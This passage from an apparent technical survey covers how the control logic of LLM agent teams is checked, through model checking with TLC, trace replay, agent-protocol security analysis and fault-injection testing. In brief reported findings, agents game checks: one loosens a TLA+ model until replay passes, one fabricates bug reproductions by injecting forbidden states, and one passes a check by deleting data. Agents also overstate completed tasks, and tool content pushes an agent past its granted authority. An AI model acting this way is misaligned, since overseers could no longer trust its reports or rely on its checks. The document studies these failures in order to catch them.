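
To isolate the effect of checking, the group ran 15 tasks under the monitor with two versions of each protocol, one that had passed TLC and one that had failed. With the failed versions, 42 of 135 runs (31.1%) ended in deadlock or livelock, compared with 19 of 135 (14.1%) with the passed ones. Average completion was 72.6% with the failed versions and 82.1% with the passed ones. The difference was smallest when no tools failed and largest with injected failures, which fits the finding that retries cause many of the deadlocks.

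This is direct evidence that searching a control model for faults and repairing them can prevent failures in a running team of agents. The benefit across all tasks is probably smaller, because the 15 pairs presumably come from the 18 tasks that needed a repair. The other 30 passed at once, so the check changed nothing in them. If the failure rate fell by 17 points across those 18 tasks, it would fall by about six points across all 48.

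Both versions of each protocol were written in PlusCal, so the gain cannot come from writing the control model down, but some of it could come from giving Claude another attempt. The study did not test how Claude does when it reviews and revises its protocol without seeing a counterexample, so it does not show how much of the gain a careful design review would have achieved.

One pair also shows that test runs can easily miss a deadlock. In a software task, the failed version allowed a developer to hold the code repository while waiting for the build server, and the agent running the tests to hold the build server while waiting for the repository. TLC found this circular wait, but neither version deadlocked in any of its nine runs. The failed version still met only 70.8% of objectives when two tools failed, compared with 100% for the repaired one. The failed version's reviewer stopped after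 three approvals, so developers who had to resubmit work may have received no answer.

### Why checked teams still got stuck

TLC had found no reachable deadlock in the versions that passed, yet 14.1% of their runs ended in deadlock or livelock. TLC's result applies to agents that follow their PlusCal steps in order. At run time, that order was only an instruction in the prompt, and the monitor accepted any declared operation at any point. Because the code accepted actions that the control model did not list, the argument that a result holds for any language model does not apply here.

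Suppose two agents each need locks X and Y, and the protocol requires both to take X first. If one agent's language model takes Y first, the monitor allows it because Y is a declared lock. Each agent can then hold one lock while waiting for the lock the other holds. The monitor may also allow a lock request that a repair removed, since repairs change the steps but not the topology.

In its summary of *TraceFix*, the group attributes the 8.8% of runs that got stuck in the main experiment to this gap. The gap is probably only part of the explanation, because the figure includes livelocks, which TLC did not check for, and 4.5% of mediator runs also got stuck even though the mediator prevents agents from breaking the coordination rules. As a remedy, the group proposes recording which step each agent has reached and rejecting operations that come out of turn, but it has not tested this.

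In *Concordat*, Sikaroudi (2026) tested a similar restriction on single agents by offering the language model only the tools allowed at the current step. The agents handled airline bookings for simulated customers. When first asked to confirm a change, the customers told the agent to get on with it but didn't say "yes". With gpt-4.1, an ordinary agent changed bookings without a "yes" in 13 of 50 tasks. The restricted agent never did, but that was guaranteed because the same keyword test unlocked the tools and scored the result.

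The restricted agent completed 22 tasks and the ordinary one 20. With Claude Haiku 5.5, the restricted agent completed 105 of 128 runs and the ordinary one 112, a difference that was not statistically significant. In most of the runs that only the ordinary agent completed, the restricted agent gave up and transferred the customer to a person. A team can get stuck in more ways than a single agent, and the mediator's low completion rate suggests that strict enforcement could reduce completion more for teams.

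### What the search left out

TLC allowed at most three messages in each channel and reported a fourth as a violation. To check whether this limit hid any faults, the group repeated the search on five hard tasks with 16 to 21 channels each, using limits of three, five and seven. Four tasks passed at every limit. Higher limits could not have changed these results, because a pass at three already shows that no channel ever holds a fourth message, so raising the limit adds no states. The remaining task, about a factory, timed out at all three limits. It is also counted among the 48 that passed, so it presumably passed with a lower limit or in a simplified form.

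When a search took too long, the usual response was to simplify the control model. Five repairs lowered its message limit or simplified its retries, while the simulated tools still failed and required retries. This can remove the behaviour that most needs checking, since retries caused all six deadlocks in which an agent stopped too early. In the paired test, passing the check brought no benefit on one task with this kind of repair and only a moderate benefit on another. The simplified protocol does pass the check, but it no longer covers everything the task requires.

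The group also chose not to check that every run finishes, because a reviewer may have good reasons to reject work any number of times. As a result, two agents that exchange drafts forever would pass the deadlock check, even if the other five were waiting for them. With a limit on rejections, TLC could check termination. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) scanned 6,549 agent projects and confirmed 68 failures in loops without a firm limit. Sikaroudi requires only that every state have some path to an end, a weaker condition that still permits repeated rejection.

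Other designs don't need to search for deadlocks. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026) derives each agent's program from a single description of the whole workflow, using a method that guarantees the programs cannot deadlock. It does not address language-model calls that never return, leaving them for future work.

A team of agents can also finish without deadlock and still produce broken work. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads a file of shared functions and starts writing code that calls one of them. Before it finishes, another agent renames that function. Both agents complete their tasks, but the new code calls a function that no longer exists. If each agent locks a file only while reading or writing it, all four properties that *TraceFix* checks can hold throughout.

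## Whether the code does what the control model says

The teams in *TraceFix* could deadlock even after TLC's search found no errors, because nothing in the running software enforced the order of steps that TLC had assumed. A model checker examines only the control model, so its result applies to the running code only if the two conform, meaning that what the model allows agrees with what the code does. When checking an invariant, the model may allow more than the code does, though this can cause some false alarms. If it allows less, the check may miss a fault in the agent.

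The code of the repaired refund agent from earlier could differ from its control model in several ways. The control model may lack an action, for example if an error handler elsewhere in the code also sends refunds. It may also treat several steps as one. The control model compares the approved order with the requested one and sends the refund in a single step, but if the code compares first and sends later, another process could change the order in between. Finally, the control model may rest on a wrong assumption about a tool. The final repair relies on the payment service ignoring repeated keys indefinitely, but a service that deletes keys after a day would pay a second refund requested two days later.

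Finally, the code may change after the search. A new tool adds an action that the search didn't include, so the old result no longer covers the agent. Changing the refund agent's prompt doesn't invalidate the result, but editing a prompt in *TraceFix* could, because there the prompts alone set the order of steps.

### Extracting the control model

Developers can keep the control model consistent with the code by generating it from the code. *Agentproof* has extractors for four agent frameworks (LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google ADK), which convert each workflow into a common graph of typed nodes and edges. Developers can rerun an extractor after every change. But the graph shows only the structure defined through the framework. It doesn't include an edge for a retry loop written in ordinary code inside one node, or show how a payment service behaves when a reply is lost.

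*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) instead reconstructs a state machine from recorded runs. This is feasible because agents use few distinct actions, between 6 and 42 in the paper's data. On tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, a single machine fitted the runs of four language models, which suggests that the tools, tasks and prompts shaped the sequence of actions more than the language model did. Such a machine is a poor basis for proving an invariant, though, because it may omit actions that the agent can take but that don't appear in the recorded runs.

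### Replaying a recorded run

Developers who write the control model by hand can compare it with logs of the real software. *Validating Traces of Distributed Programs Against TLA+ Specifications* (Cirstea, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024) describes how to do this with TLC. The developer adds logging calls where the code changes shared state, such as when it sends a message. Each log entry can name the action and give the new values of some variables. TLC then searches the control model, allowing only steps that match the next line of the log, and tries every possible value for anything the log omits. The recorded run passes if the control model allows at least one finite run consistent with the log.

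Suppose the refund agent's developer records a run in which the payment service never replies:

| Line | Event in the log | States of the control model that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Language model asks for approval of order A | 1 |
| 2 | Person approves A | 1 |
| 3 | Software sends a refund for A | 1 |
| 4 | No reply, software resends | 2 |
| 5 | No reply, software gives up | 2 |
| 6 | Software sends a refund for A | 0 |

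Two states fit lines 4 and 5 because the log cannot show whether the service paid. No state fits line 6, because giving up clears the approval in the control model and the language model would then have to ask the person again. The code evidently clears the approval only after a refund succeeds.

Neither invariant fails in this run, because the payment service ignores a second request with the same key. But the 84 states no longer describe the code. If the developer later changed the keys to allow partial refunds, one approval could lead to two payouts. The developer can either correct the code or change the control model so that it keeps the approval, then run the search again.

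A more detailed log can reveal a mismatch sooner. If the log had included the approval flag, replay would have failed at line 5, where the code still had an approval and the control model did not. With only events in the log, a run that ended at line 5 would have passed. Sparse logs also slow the search. For a protocol with 16 participants, Cirstea and colleagues needed 91 states to check a fully detailed log. When the log contained only event names, TLC's usual breadth-first search did not finish within an hour, and a depth-first search needed about 557,000 states.

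A mismatch can come from the specification as well as the code. Cirstea and colleagues found mismatches in every system they tried. One was a fault in the code of a transaction manager that should wait until every participant reports that it is ready. The code counted messages instead of participants, so a participant that resent its message after a timeout was counted twice, and the manager could commit too early. An agent that needs approval from three people could make the same mistake. In another system, the specification was too strict because it forbade a node from sending itself a message, which the code allowed. It also described passing a token between nodes as one step, while the code sent the token in one step and received it in another.

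Engineers working on Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework, a platform for distributed services, wrote a specification from the source code and corrected it by replaying runs from the existing tests. A search of the corrected specification then found serious safety violations. The engineers turned those counterexamples into new tests, which confirmed previously unknown faults in the code. Replay is now one of the automatic checks on changes to the framework.

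### Tests and counterexamples on the real software

Recorded runs contain only the situations that occurred, and Cirstea and colleagues relied on random delays and failures to vary them. A control model lets developers choose the situations. They take a path through the model, turn each step into an input to the code, such as a reply from the language model or a failure of the payment service, and compare the code's state with the control model's after each step. If the paths cover every transition, they include the one where the refund agent gives up, even if the payment service has never failed twice in practice.

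*MANTRA* (2026) applies a related idea to tool-using agents. It represents a procedure as a transition system and generates checks on the agent's whole sequence of tool calls. In one scenario, an employee requests a computer monitor that is in stock, so a run fails if the agent creates a purchase order at any point. Checking only the final state could not show whether the agent had followed the procedure.

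Developers can also run a counterexample on the real software. An adapter translates each action in the control model into a call to the code, and the test checks the invariant after every call. If the violation occurs, the code has the fault too. If it does not, the control model may allow something that the code prevents, or the test may have failed to reproduce the right timing.

### Specula

*Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, July 2026) describes a system that has coding agents carry out this whole process. The agents read a project's code, documentation and bug reports, and write invariants, citing evidence for each. They then write a TLA+ model whose actions follow the branches and updates in the code, add logging, and replay recorded runs. If a run does not fit the TLA+ model, they repair the model or the logging.

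A language model can make any replay succeed by loosening the TLA+ model until it accepts the recorded run. In one repair, for the database Kudu, the agent changed the model to let a server overwrite the end of its log unconditionally. The model then matched the recorded runs, but it also let a delayed message erase an entry that the servers had already committed. Specula therefore searches each repaired model for violations of the protocol's known invariants, and this search exposed the mistake. When a search of the finished model finds a violation, the agents try to reproduce it in a test of the real code, and Specula forbids them to create the faulty state directly.

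Cheng and colleagues ran Specula on 48 systems and found 249 bugs, 207 of them new. They had reported 89 to the developers, who had confirmed 68. On five of the systems, they compared Specula with Claude Code, using the same language model and prompts. Specula found 62 bugs, Claude Code alone found 2, and Claude Code with TLA+ tools found 3. Claude Code with TLA+ tools had a model checker but no process for making its models match the code. On a benchmark of model quality, it scored 75% for conformance and Specula scored 100%.

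The comparison does not isolate the effect of conformance, because Specula also checked more invariants and built separate models for risky scenarios. It also cost 5 to 37 times as much per system as Claude Code alone, and the other agents did not get a matching budget. Even so, the gap between 3 bugs and 62 is strong evidence that giving a coding agent a model checker is not enough.

Claude Code produced five false positives when working alone and two when using TLA+ tools, all in a library for authenticating hardware devices. One came from an invariant that was too strong because it assumed the software had verified a certificate, which the protocol did not guarantee. Another came from a model in which a message could arrive after a client had unsubscribed, which the code prevents.

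Specula reported no false positives, mainly because it tries to reproduce each violation before reporting it. Of the violations that reached this stage, 47.5% were real bugs, and the agents dismissed 48.8% using evidence from the system. About half of the violations therefore did not hold for the code, even though the models had already passed replay. Reproduction can also fail. With a weaker language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, 39 false bugs reached this stage, and in six cases the agent "reproduced" the bug by injecting an illegal state into the running system, which its instructions prohibited.

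Specula was applied to databases, network software and concurrent libraries, not AI agents. Its methods should also work on agents, since their control logic is also ordinary code with states, messages and retries. Its bug counts don't predict how many bugs an agent will have, because Specula looks for faults that depend on timing between threads or machines, and a single agent loop has fewer opportunities for those than a database does.

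### Faults in agent protocols

More direct evidence comes from the protocols that agents use to communicate. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools, and Agent-to-Agent (A2A) lets them delegate tasks to one another. In June 2026, *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* built control models from the written specifications of five such protocols and applied eleven security checks to each. Of the 55 protocol-check combinations, 35 failed, 10 passed and 10 did not apply or went unchecked. The paper then tested the software kits that developers use to implement the protocols.

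By the paper's main count, 12 of the 35 failures also occurred in the kits, while the other 23 remained findings about the specifications. The exact split is uncertain because the paper's summary of its kit tests lists 20 confirmed failures, including eight in two protocols for which the main table shows none. One failure clearly did not reproduce. The control model of MCP failed a check on how sessions handle errors, but in the real kit the HTTP layer, which the model had left out, compensated for the gap.

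A confirmed failure is not always a bug in the kit, because some checks go beyond what the specification requires. MCP requires servers to sanitise tool output, and the kit broke this rule by forwarding five test inputs unchanged. A2A sets no limit on how far an agent may pass on authority it has received, so a kit that allows unlimited delegation conforms to A2A, and the weakness is in the specification.

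Other failures appeared only when the researchers combined protocols. They modelled eight combinations and found counterexamples to 30 of 43 security requirements. In one, content from a tool on the MCP side leads an agent on the A2A side to act with more authority than it was granted, and neither side has a complete record of how that happened. Neither protocol covers the software that connects the two. Most of these 30 findings are still claims about control models. Nine tests covered two of the eight combinations, and four of those tests only inspected code or data types. The researchers had no production software to test for the other six.

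*AgentRFC*, a March 2026 paper with the same first two authors, has separate labels for counterexamples that may not be faults. "Model-Fail" means the person or program writing the control model added an assumption that the specification does not support. "Ambiguity-Fail" means the specification can be read in more than one way. Without these labels, a modelling mistake could be reported as a security flaw.

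*AgentRFC* also warns that agent protocols change quickly, and calls its results "versioned evidence" because they apply only to particular snapshots. It describes ANP as the Agent Negotiation Protocol, a white paper with a minimal message format. Three months later, the June analysis describes ANP as the Agent Network Protocol, gives its message format a passing result and credits it with the strongest built-in security mechanisms of the five. The two papers do not establish whether the protocol changed or the researchers modelled different documents.

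Developers can limit this drift by recording the versions of the code, framework and protocols with each result, and by replaying runs whenever one of them changes. An agent that discovers its tools through MCP needs a further safeguard, because a server can offer it a new action even if the agent's own code hasn't changed. The software could refuse any tool that was not in the control model.

### Properties that pass because nothing happens

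A control model can also pass because it does too little. Suppose the author of the refund model misspells a state name, so the action `Refund` waits for the step "choose" instead of "choosing". The language model can then never send a refund. TLC finishes after 24 reachable states instead of 84, and both invariants hold because the service never pays anything.

A property holds vacuously when the situation it covers never arises. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) uses the example "every request is eventually acknowledged", which is true of any system that never makes a request. *AgentRFC* has a rule of the same form, which requires that if a session has closed, its credentials have been revoked. A control model in which no session ever closes would pass it.

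The usual definition of vacuity also provides a test. A property is vacuous if replacing part of it with any other formula doesn't change the result. One of the refund invariants is that if an order has been refunded, the person said yes to it. Replacing the second half with "false" gives "no order has ever been refunded". In a working control model, TLC should find a counterexample in four steps. In the misspelt model, the altered property also passes, so the original pass doesn't show that refunds require a yes.

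Merz (2018), in *TLC fails to invalidate temporal invariant*, similarly recommends checking properties that should be false, and looking at the state count and coverage report after every successful search. The coverage report can reveal actions that never become possible, which the TLA+ tools' *Model Checking Results Page* calls a common error. In this example, it would show that `Refund` never happened. Replaying any real run that included a refund would also expose the misspelling.

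Vacuous results are common in early drafts. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026) quotes an early report on hardware verification at IBM, which found that about 20% of properties passed trivially in the first runs. Each trivial pass pointed to a real problem in the design, the property or the modelled environment. Language models make similar mistakes. In *TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026), three frontier models from 2025 wrote 300 specifications, and 30 passed TLC. Nine of the 30 never left their initial state, and another nine checked only that variables had the right type.

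Bisharat and colleagues also tried a stricter test, in which they replaced the whole invariant with "true", ran TLC again, and counted the original as meaningful only if the new run failed. This is a poor test because "true" holds in every state, so the new run should normally pass however useful the original invariant was. Replacing only the invariant's conclusion with "false" is a better test, because that run fails if the invariant's condition is ever met.

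The same problem affects checks in an agent's running code. Bhardwaj and colleagues examined their own catalogue of agent loops, in which a separate check decides whether the agent has finished, and found 47 vacuous checks that had passed review. In one loop, the agent had to repair a set of accounts, and the check required that debits equal credits and that every transaction have a category. The agent could satisfy both conditions by deleting all the transactions. The prompt prohibited this, but nothing in the code prevented it. The repaired check also requires the original transactions to be present.

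After such repairs, the checks rejected all 209 deliberately damaged results in the test set. When Bhardwaj and colleagues then damaged the results in new ways, the same checks accepted 23.3% of the damaged results.

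## Running the real control code with scripted replies and injected faults

Developers can avoid mismatches between a control model and the code by testing the code directly. The product's own loop, permission rules, retries and counters run as they would for a customer. Developers replace only the language model, the tools, the clock and the source of random numbers. These tests need no control model, but they do not search every reachable state.

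### Scripted replies

A scripted reply is a fixed answer that replaces the language model's output. The agent's code calls a stand-in that has the same interface as the language model and returns the next reply on a list. If that reply is a call to a booking tool, for example, the code handles it as usual. To test what happens when the language model requests a forbidden tool three times in a row, a developer can write those three replies.

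*Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) combines scripted replies, or mocks, with traces and assertions. A trace records each step of a turn, including calls to the language model, tools and memory. An assertion is a line of test code that compares the trace with the expected behaviour and fails the test if they differ. Assertions can check which tools the agent called and with what arguments, so nobody has to judge the wording of its answers. The same test still works after the developer translates the customer's request into German or Chinese.

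One of their case studies, from BMW and Amazon Web Services, is a prototype assistant for drivers. In one test, scripted replies take the agent through a greeting, a scan of the vehicle and a report that everything is fine, so every run reaches the same point before the real language model takes over. The driver then asks for winter tyres next Monday, and the assertions check that the agent lists the available appointments and books one for fitting winter tyres.

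The other case study is an agent that helps engineers find the cause of cloud failures. One test checks that the agent looks up the system's architecture before it reads the logs, because different services report similar errors. Other tests script the tools' results so that the logs point to an invented cause, such as a missing network rule, without anyone having to break a real cloud account.

Kohl and colleagues report that their developers felt they detected faults earlier and diagnosed them faster, but the study did not compare projects with and without these tests. Their tests of the driver assistant executed all but one of the 136 statements in the files they measured. This coverage does not show whether the tests included lost replies, because the line that sends a booking request can run in every test without any reply being lost.

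### Recorded tool results

Developers can also record a real run and replay its results. Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, use this to turn an incident into a test. Their software saves the input and output of each language model call, tool call and routing decision. The developer chooses which steps to run live with new code, and the software replays the rest from the record.

In one of six constructed incidents, a user wants to sell about $1,000 worth of shares. The order tool treats 1,000 as the number of shares and sells about $190,000 worth. The test replays the language model's original tool call and runs the order tool live. The test fails with the old code and passes once the tool has a cap.

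The choice of what to run live affects which faults the tests catch. Chawla and Koul made 192 small changes to the repaired tools, such as altering a comparison. Tests that ran the tool live caught 51 of them. Tests that served everything from the record caught none, because the changed code never ran. Of the 141 changes the live tests missed, 110 made no difference on the recorded input, for example because that input never reached the changed line. The other 31 altered only output fields that the tests deliberately ignored. All six agents had three steps, no retries and a simulated language model, so the study shows that the mechanism works but not how many faults it would catch in a real agent.

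### Clocks, random numbers and schedules

A test with scripted replies and recorded results can still vary between runs if the code reads the time or draws a random number. The agent's code therefore has to get the time and random numbers from the test environment, as *Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation* (2026) recommends. *CFAgentBench* (2026), a test environment for agents in construction finance, also derives record identifiers from the data instead of the time. An automatic check rebuilds the starting data and requires every byte to match.

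A controlled clock makes long waits quick to test. The clock in Li's sandbox jumps forward when the agent waits, which allowed Li to test a rule that waits an hour before checking whether a timed-out request went through. The rule still led to duplicates in 16% of episodes when requests could stay in flight for anything from 40 seconds to two hours.

The developer can also set the clock to test timings that would rarely occur by chance. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* computes each idempotency key from the agent, the action, its contents and a time bucket. If the software recomputes the key for a retry after the bucket has changed, the service will treat the retry as a new request. A test can check for this by starting just before the bucket changes.

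Seeds make random choices repeatable. *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (2026) uses a seed to decide which tool calls fail, with a mild profile in which 3% of calls time out and a harsh one in which 10% do. A seed can also fix the order in which parts of a program run. *SchedCheck* (2026) tests event-driven programs made of blocks, rather than AI agents. It holds the clock, random numbers and identifiers fixed and changes only this order, so any difference in the result must come from the order. The same approach would suit tests of two agents that share a file.

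Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, measured how well such controls work. They reran the recorded code from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. When they seeded the random number generator once at the start, 42 replays matched the original's printed output, database changes and test verdict. When they reset the generator before every step, 68 did. Most of the 29 mismatches under the single seed were harmless, since in 25 of them the first difference was the expiry time in a login token. In the other four, the output and verdict matched but the database did not.

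Two replays can pass all three checks and still differ in ways that matter later. In one run with 20 logins, replaying with a single seed produced 20 different login tokens, while resetting the generator produced the same token 20 times. Both replays passed. Liu and Lu then added code that logged out with the latest token and tried to use the first one. The first token still worked in the replay with different tokens, but the logout had cancelled it in the replay where they were all the same. A developer who replays an incident and then runs new code from that point could have the same problem.

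### Faults at the tool boundary

Fault injection means deliberately causing errors, delays or wrong results in the agent's tool calls. Each kind of fault tests a different part of the control logic.

| Injected fault | What happens in the test | Control rule it exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | No reply arrives, although the action may have happened | The retry limit, and the check for an earlier effect before resending |
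| Missing tool | The tool disappears from the list of available tools | Switching to another tool or handing over to a person |
| Changed schema | The tool rejects a parameter because its name has changed | Validating arguments and reloading the tool's description |
| Partial result | The tool saves half of a batch, then reports an error | Resending only the missing items |
| Stale or wrong value | The call succeeds and returns wrong data in the right format | Checks on dates, ranges and agreement with other sources |
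| Duplicate delivery | The service receives the same request twice | Attaching an idempotency key to the first attempt |

Duplicate delivery is easy to overlook because the agent receives only a normal success response. Frontier language models caused a duplicate in 74% of Li's episodes with this fault because nothing prompted them to check. Li's tests therefore compare the task with the service's own record of what it did. The agent's final report would be less reliable, because the agent reported completing the task in 90% of the episodes with a duplicate.

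A rule that helps with one fault can do harm with another. For example, a retry can succeed after a temporary rate limit but not after the service has suspended the account. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) includes this distinction in its faults. Li also tested software that silently retried failed calls up to three times, as many client libraries do. With these retries, the share of episodes in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%.

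*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Babu and Agrawal, 2026) compared agents with different recovery rules on 100 tasks with identical fault schedules. One agent classified each fault and chose a matching response, such as repairing an argument or fetching fresh data. It completed 98.8% of tasks, while an agent that only retried completed 94.5% and one that made a new plan each time completed 93.8%. The gap widened when only one recovery attempt was allowed, with completion rates of 94.0%, 85.3% and 88.2%, respectively. The injected faults came from the same list of failure types that the rules were designed to handle, so the advantage may be smaller for other faults.

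### Loud and quiet failures

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) compares agent runs that differ in a single tool response. It first runs the agent with its real tools and stores their responses, then reruns the agent using the stored responses with one altered. If the developer repairs the agent, a third run applies the same fault to the repaired version. The test suite has 12 types of fault, with ten scenarios each. Four types are tool errors such as timeouts, four are bad data with no error message, and four are malicious content.

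Of the five agents tested, the one using DeepSeek V4 Pro passed the most scenarios, 105 of 120, and the one using Llama 3.3 70B passed the fewest, 77. All five did worst on the 40 bad-data scenarios, of which the DeepSeek agent passed 29 and the Llama agent 13. In one scenario, the agent had to give India's current population, but the altered response it received contained the 2011 census figure. Three agents presented that figure as current, although the response included the year.

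Adding a retry rule to the Llama agent raised its score on timeouts from 3 to 10 out of 10, but its score on stale data fell from 4 to 3. The rule also raised the score on refused permissions from 3 to 10, which points to a weakness in the test. The injected refusal presumably applied only to the first call, whereas a real one usually lasts until somebody changes the permissions. Small differences in these scores may be due to chance, since the Llama agent without any repair passed 77 scenarios in the main comparison and 72 when Mazumder and Lia measured it again as a baseline for the repairs.

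*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) looks more closely at the role of the error message. A timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter are "loud" failures because the agent receives an error. A "quiet" failure returns a plausible wrong value, such as a number changed by 20% to 60% or a list with an item removed. Six language models attempted 24 tasks, with at most one fault per trial. The analysis left out 226 of the 1,920 trials because the planned fault never occurred. The remaining 1,694 included 384 with no planned fault.

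Agents treated a loud failure as a problem in 91.3% of trials and a quiet one in 58.8%. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call had succeeded. The rates for the three loud faults were within one percentage point of each other, so the error message seems to matter more than the kind of fault. A second language model judged from the agent's words whether it had noticed a problem, and agreed with a human in 86% of the cases both had judged. An agent that noticed a problem but didn't mention it would count as having missed it.

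Kraishan also added a line to the prompt asking the agent to check every result. For the two language models tested, the detection rate for quiet failures barely changed, from 60.6% to 59.6%. Checks in the control code seem more promising where the developer can state a rule, such as that a population figure must be less than two years old.

The trials also show why a fault test needs repeated runs without faults. Two clean runs of the same task reached the same final state only 63.3% of the time, so the 59.6% match rate between runs with a timeout and clean runs doesn't show that timeouts did serious damage. Only a missing tool clearly lowered the match rate, to 39.9%.

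After a fault, agents also called the same tool at least three times in a row in 12.5% to 22.2% of trials, depending on the fault, but with identical arguments in under 2%. A loop-detection rule that counts identical calls, like the one in Gemini CLI, would miss most of these repetitions, though some were probably sensible retries.

### Whether larger language models cope better

In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) built MCP-Injector, which sits between an agent and its MCP tools to inject faults. To choose a realistic mix of faults, they classified 57,240 discussions of code problems and changes from 1,774 public MCP projects. In this mix, 91% of faults are permanent, meaning they recur on every matching call. This probably overstates their share in practice, because people are more likely to report a fault that persists.

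The experiment covered two versions of the language model gpt-oss, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, on 25 tasks in three agent frameworks, for 1,350 runs in total. With faults, the average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The larger version finished 91.1% of its runs under faults and the smaller one 95.6%. The larger version also kept no greater share of its fault-free score, though the uncertainty is wide enough that either version could have a modest advantage. Because the two versions scored about the same without faults, the experiment provides little evidence about whether a more capable language model would cope better.

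They also faced slightly different faults. MCP-Injector chooses each fault from a seed and the agent's calls so far, so two agents with the same seed get different faults once their calls differ. The larger version faced an average of 4.6 faults per run and the smaller one 3.9. The average varied more between frameworks, from 1.8 to 8.6, so it is hard to tell which framework handled errors best.

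Li's results suggest that a better language model helps when the agent can find out what happened. For faults that an immediate check could resolve, such as a lost reply, the choice of language model accounted for 53% of the explained variation in duplicates. For requests that were still in flight or arrived twice, it accounted for 8%, and the properties of the tool accounted for 81%. A better model helps even less with permanent faults, because no language model can get data from a tool that never returns it.

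The structure of the workflow can also matter more than the language model. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) injected faults into messages between agents in over 29,000 runs. Under these faults, teams with a flat structure completed 53.0% of tasks, while sequential and hierarchical teams completed about 3%. The flat teams did better mainly when evidence could reach the deciding agent by another route. In matched comparisons, switching to the flat structure turned 19% to 27% of failures into successes, while switching the language model did so for 0.2% to 4.5%.

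### Why idempotency is not enough for recovery

An idempotency key makes a repeated request harmless. But after a crash, the software may have no record of whether the first attempt worked, or even that it was in the middle of a payment.

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested the control code separately from the language model's decisions. Xu recorded 96 replies from two language models and fed the same replies to several versions of the control code while injecting ten kinds of fault, including crashes at chosen points. The study ran 7,513 trials on Windows and repeated them on Linux. A separate log at the target service recorded what actually happened.

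The full version writes each action to a ledger before sending it, attaches a key, and queries the service after a crash to check whether the action took place. In 200 trials with crashes or repeated requests, it never repeated an effect, while each of three simpler versions repeated effects in 117. Xu then removed one part at a time. Removing the query caused no duplicates, but the software could not determine whether the action had happened in any of 100 crashes that followed a successful action. Removing the ledger and its related checks also caused no duplicates, but all 170 actions tested for this were missing from the software's own records. Recovery succeeded in 200 of 300 trials, compared with all 300 for the full version.

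Li proves that resending a request under the same key until a reply arrives makes the action happen exactly once. When Xu's software finds an unfinished action, it reports the outcome as ambiguous instead of resending the request, so some of the uncertainty in these results comes from that rule. A key can support recovery if the service honours it, but the software also needs a record that survives a crash, showing which action was unfinished and which key it used, and a rule for finishing the action.

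*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) lists what can go wrong when a tool call's outcome is unknown. An idempotency key prevents a duplicate payment, but assuming success may leave the bill unpaid, and sending a refund to be safe may return money the customer never paid. To prevent these errors, the service must provide a way to check the outcome, such as a status query. Trofimov and Novikov surveyed 98,291 tools on public MCP servers and concluded that MCP's standard annotations cannot fully describe any of the capabilities needed.

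Recovery also has drawbacks. Xu's full version ran at about one-seventh of the speed of the simplest one. The full version does not mark an action complete without a saved record, so 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved when faults interfered with saving that record. The trials reuse only 24 constructed cases, so the study covers fewer different situations than the number of trials suggests.

### Telling faulty code from poor decisions

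A failed run does not by itself show whether the control code or the language model was at fault. *cua-speedrun* (2026) studies agents that operate a computer and compares the language model's output with what the software did. In one case, Gemini's output specified scrolling down by five clicks, but the control code scrolled up by 600. The code for Qwen3.5 carried out the first of several tool calls and silently dropped the rest. In another case the error came from the language model, which described a triple-click but specified a double-click in its tool call.

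Scripted replies make this comparison repeatable. The developer scripts the reply from the failed run and checks what the code does with it. If the reply was correct and the code again does something else, the code is at fault. If the reply was bad and the code followed it exactly, the developer replaces it with a good one. If the run now succeeds, the control code can complete the task and the language model made a poor decision. The developer can then put the live language model back at that one point, keep every earlier step scripted, and run the test repeatedly to see how often the model decides badly. If the bad reply caused a forbidden action, the code is also at fault, because it should have blocked the action.

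The control code may still be the cause of a poor decision, because it determines what information the language model receives. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) compares runs of the same language model on the same tasks under different control code. Differences in outcome usually depended on whether the code returned a failure as usable feedback. In one task, Kimi K3 ran a command in the image editor GIMP that never finished. One agent stopped the command at a time limit and reported this to the model, which recovered and completed the task. The other agent had no time limit, so the model received no report of the problem and the run failed. A developer can test for this without a live language model by injecting a command that hangs and checking that the next input to the scripted stand-in contains an error.

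### Replies nobody wrote and paths nobody recorded

A script covers only the replies somebody thought of. A developer who writes only sensible replies may never script the repeated request that exposes the refund agent's eight-step fault. Developers can reduce this problem by turning counterexamples from a control model into scripts.

Recordings have a different limit, because they contain responses only to the calls the agent made at the time. Suppose the original agent looked up order A and a new version looks up order B first. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) points out that a fixed list of responses is not enough here, and that the test needs an explicit rule for calls that match nothing in the record. Chawla and Koul's software stops the test if a recorded step happens more or fewer times than before, but it doesn't detect the same steps in a different order.

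Mazumder and Lia's software instead sends unmatched calls to the real tools. This lets the test continue, but it is safe only if those tools are read-only or isolated. For payments and other irreversible actions, *CFAgentBench* records the request, changes nothing and replies that the action is waiting for human approval. A simulated tool could also answer any call, but the test would then depend on how closely the simulation matches the real tool.

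Mixing recorded and live tools can also create situations that would never occur in use. If a recorded reply shows that a refund succeeded but the agent then checks the balance in a live test account, the balance will not have changed. The agent may then send the refund again, and the test will report a fault that the recording caused.

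## Which faults execution finds and design review misses

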